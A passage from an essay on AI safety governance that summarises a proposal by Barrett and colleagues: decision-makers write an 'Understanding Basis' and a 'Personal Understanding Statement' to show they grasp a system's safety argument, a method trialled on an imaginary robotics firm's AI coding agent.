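They propose that the decision-makers produce two further documents. The first, an *Understanding Basis*, sets out whether the argument for safety holds together, what facts support it, and where it conflicts with other knowledge. It also lists the argument's simplifications and explains why they are close enough to the truth for the decision. In the second, a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the person who decides has to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions,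 challenge it and revise it. She also has to record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. They changed both the system and the argument for its safety as a result, which suggests that the method is more than paperwork. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so we don't know whether they can distinguish someone who understands a system from someone who has prepared well for questions.

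This kind of account would have helped Obama more than a list of percentages, because it would have shown him why his advisers disagreed. It gives a reader far more to challenge than a point estimate does. But it could run to hundreds of pages without anyone saying how likely a disaster is, or even whether the probability is above 5.9%.
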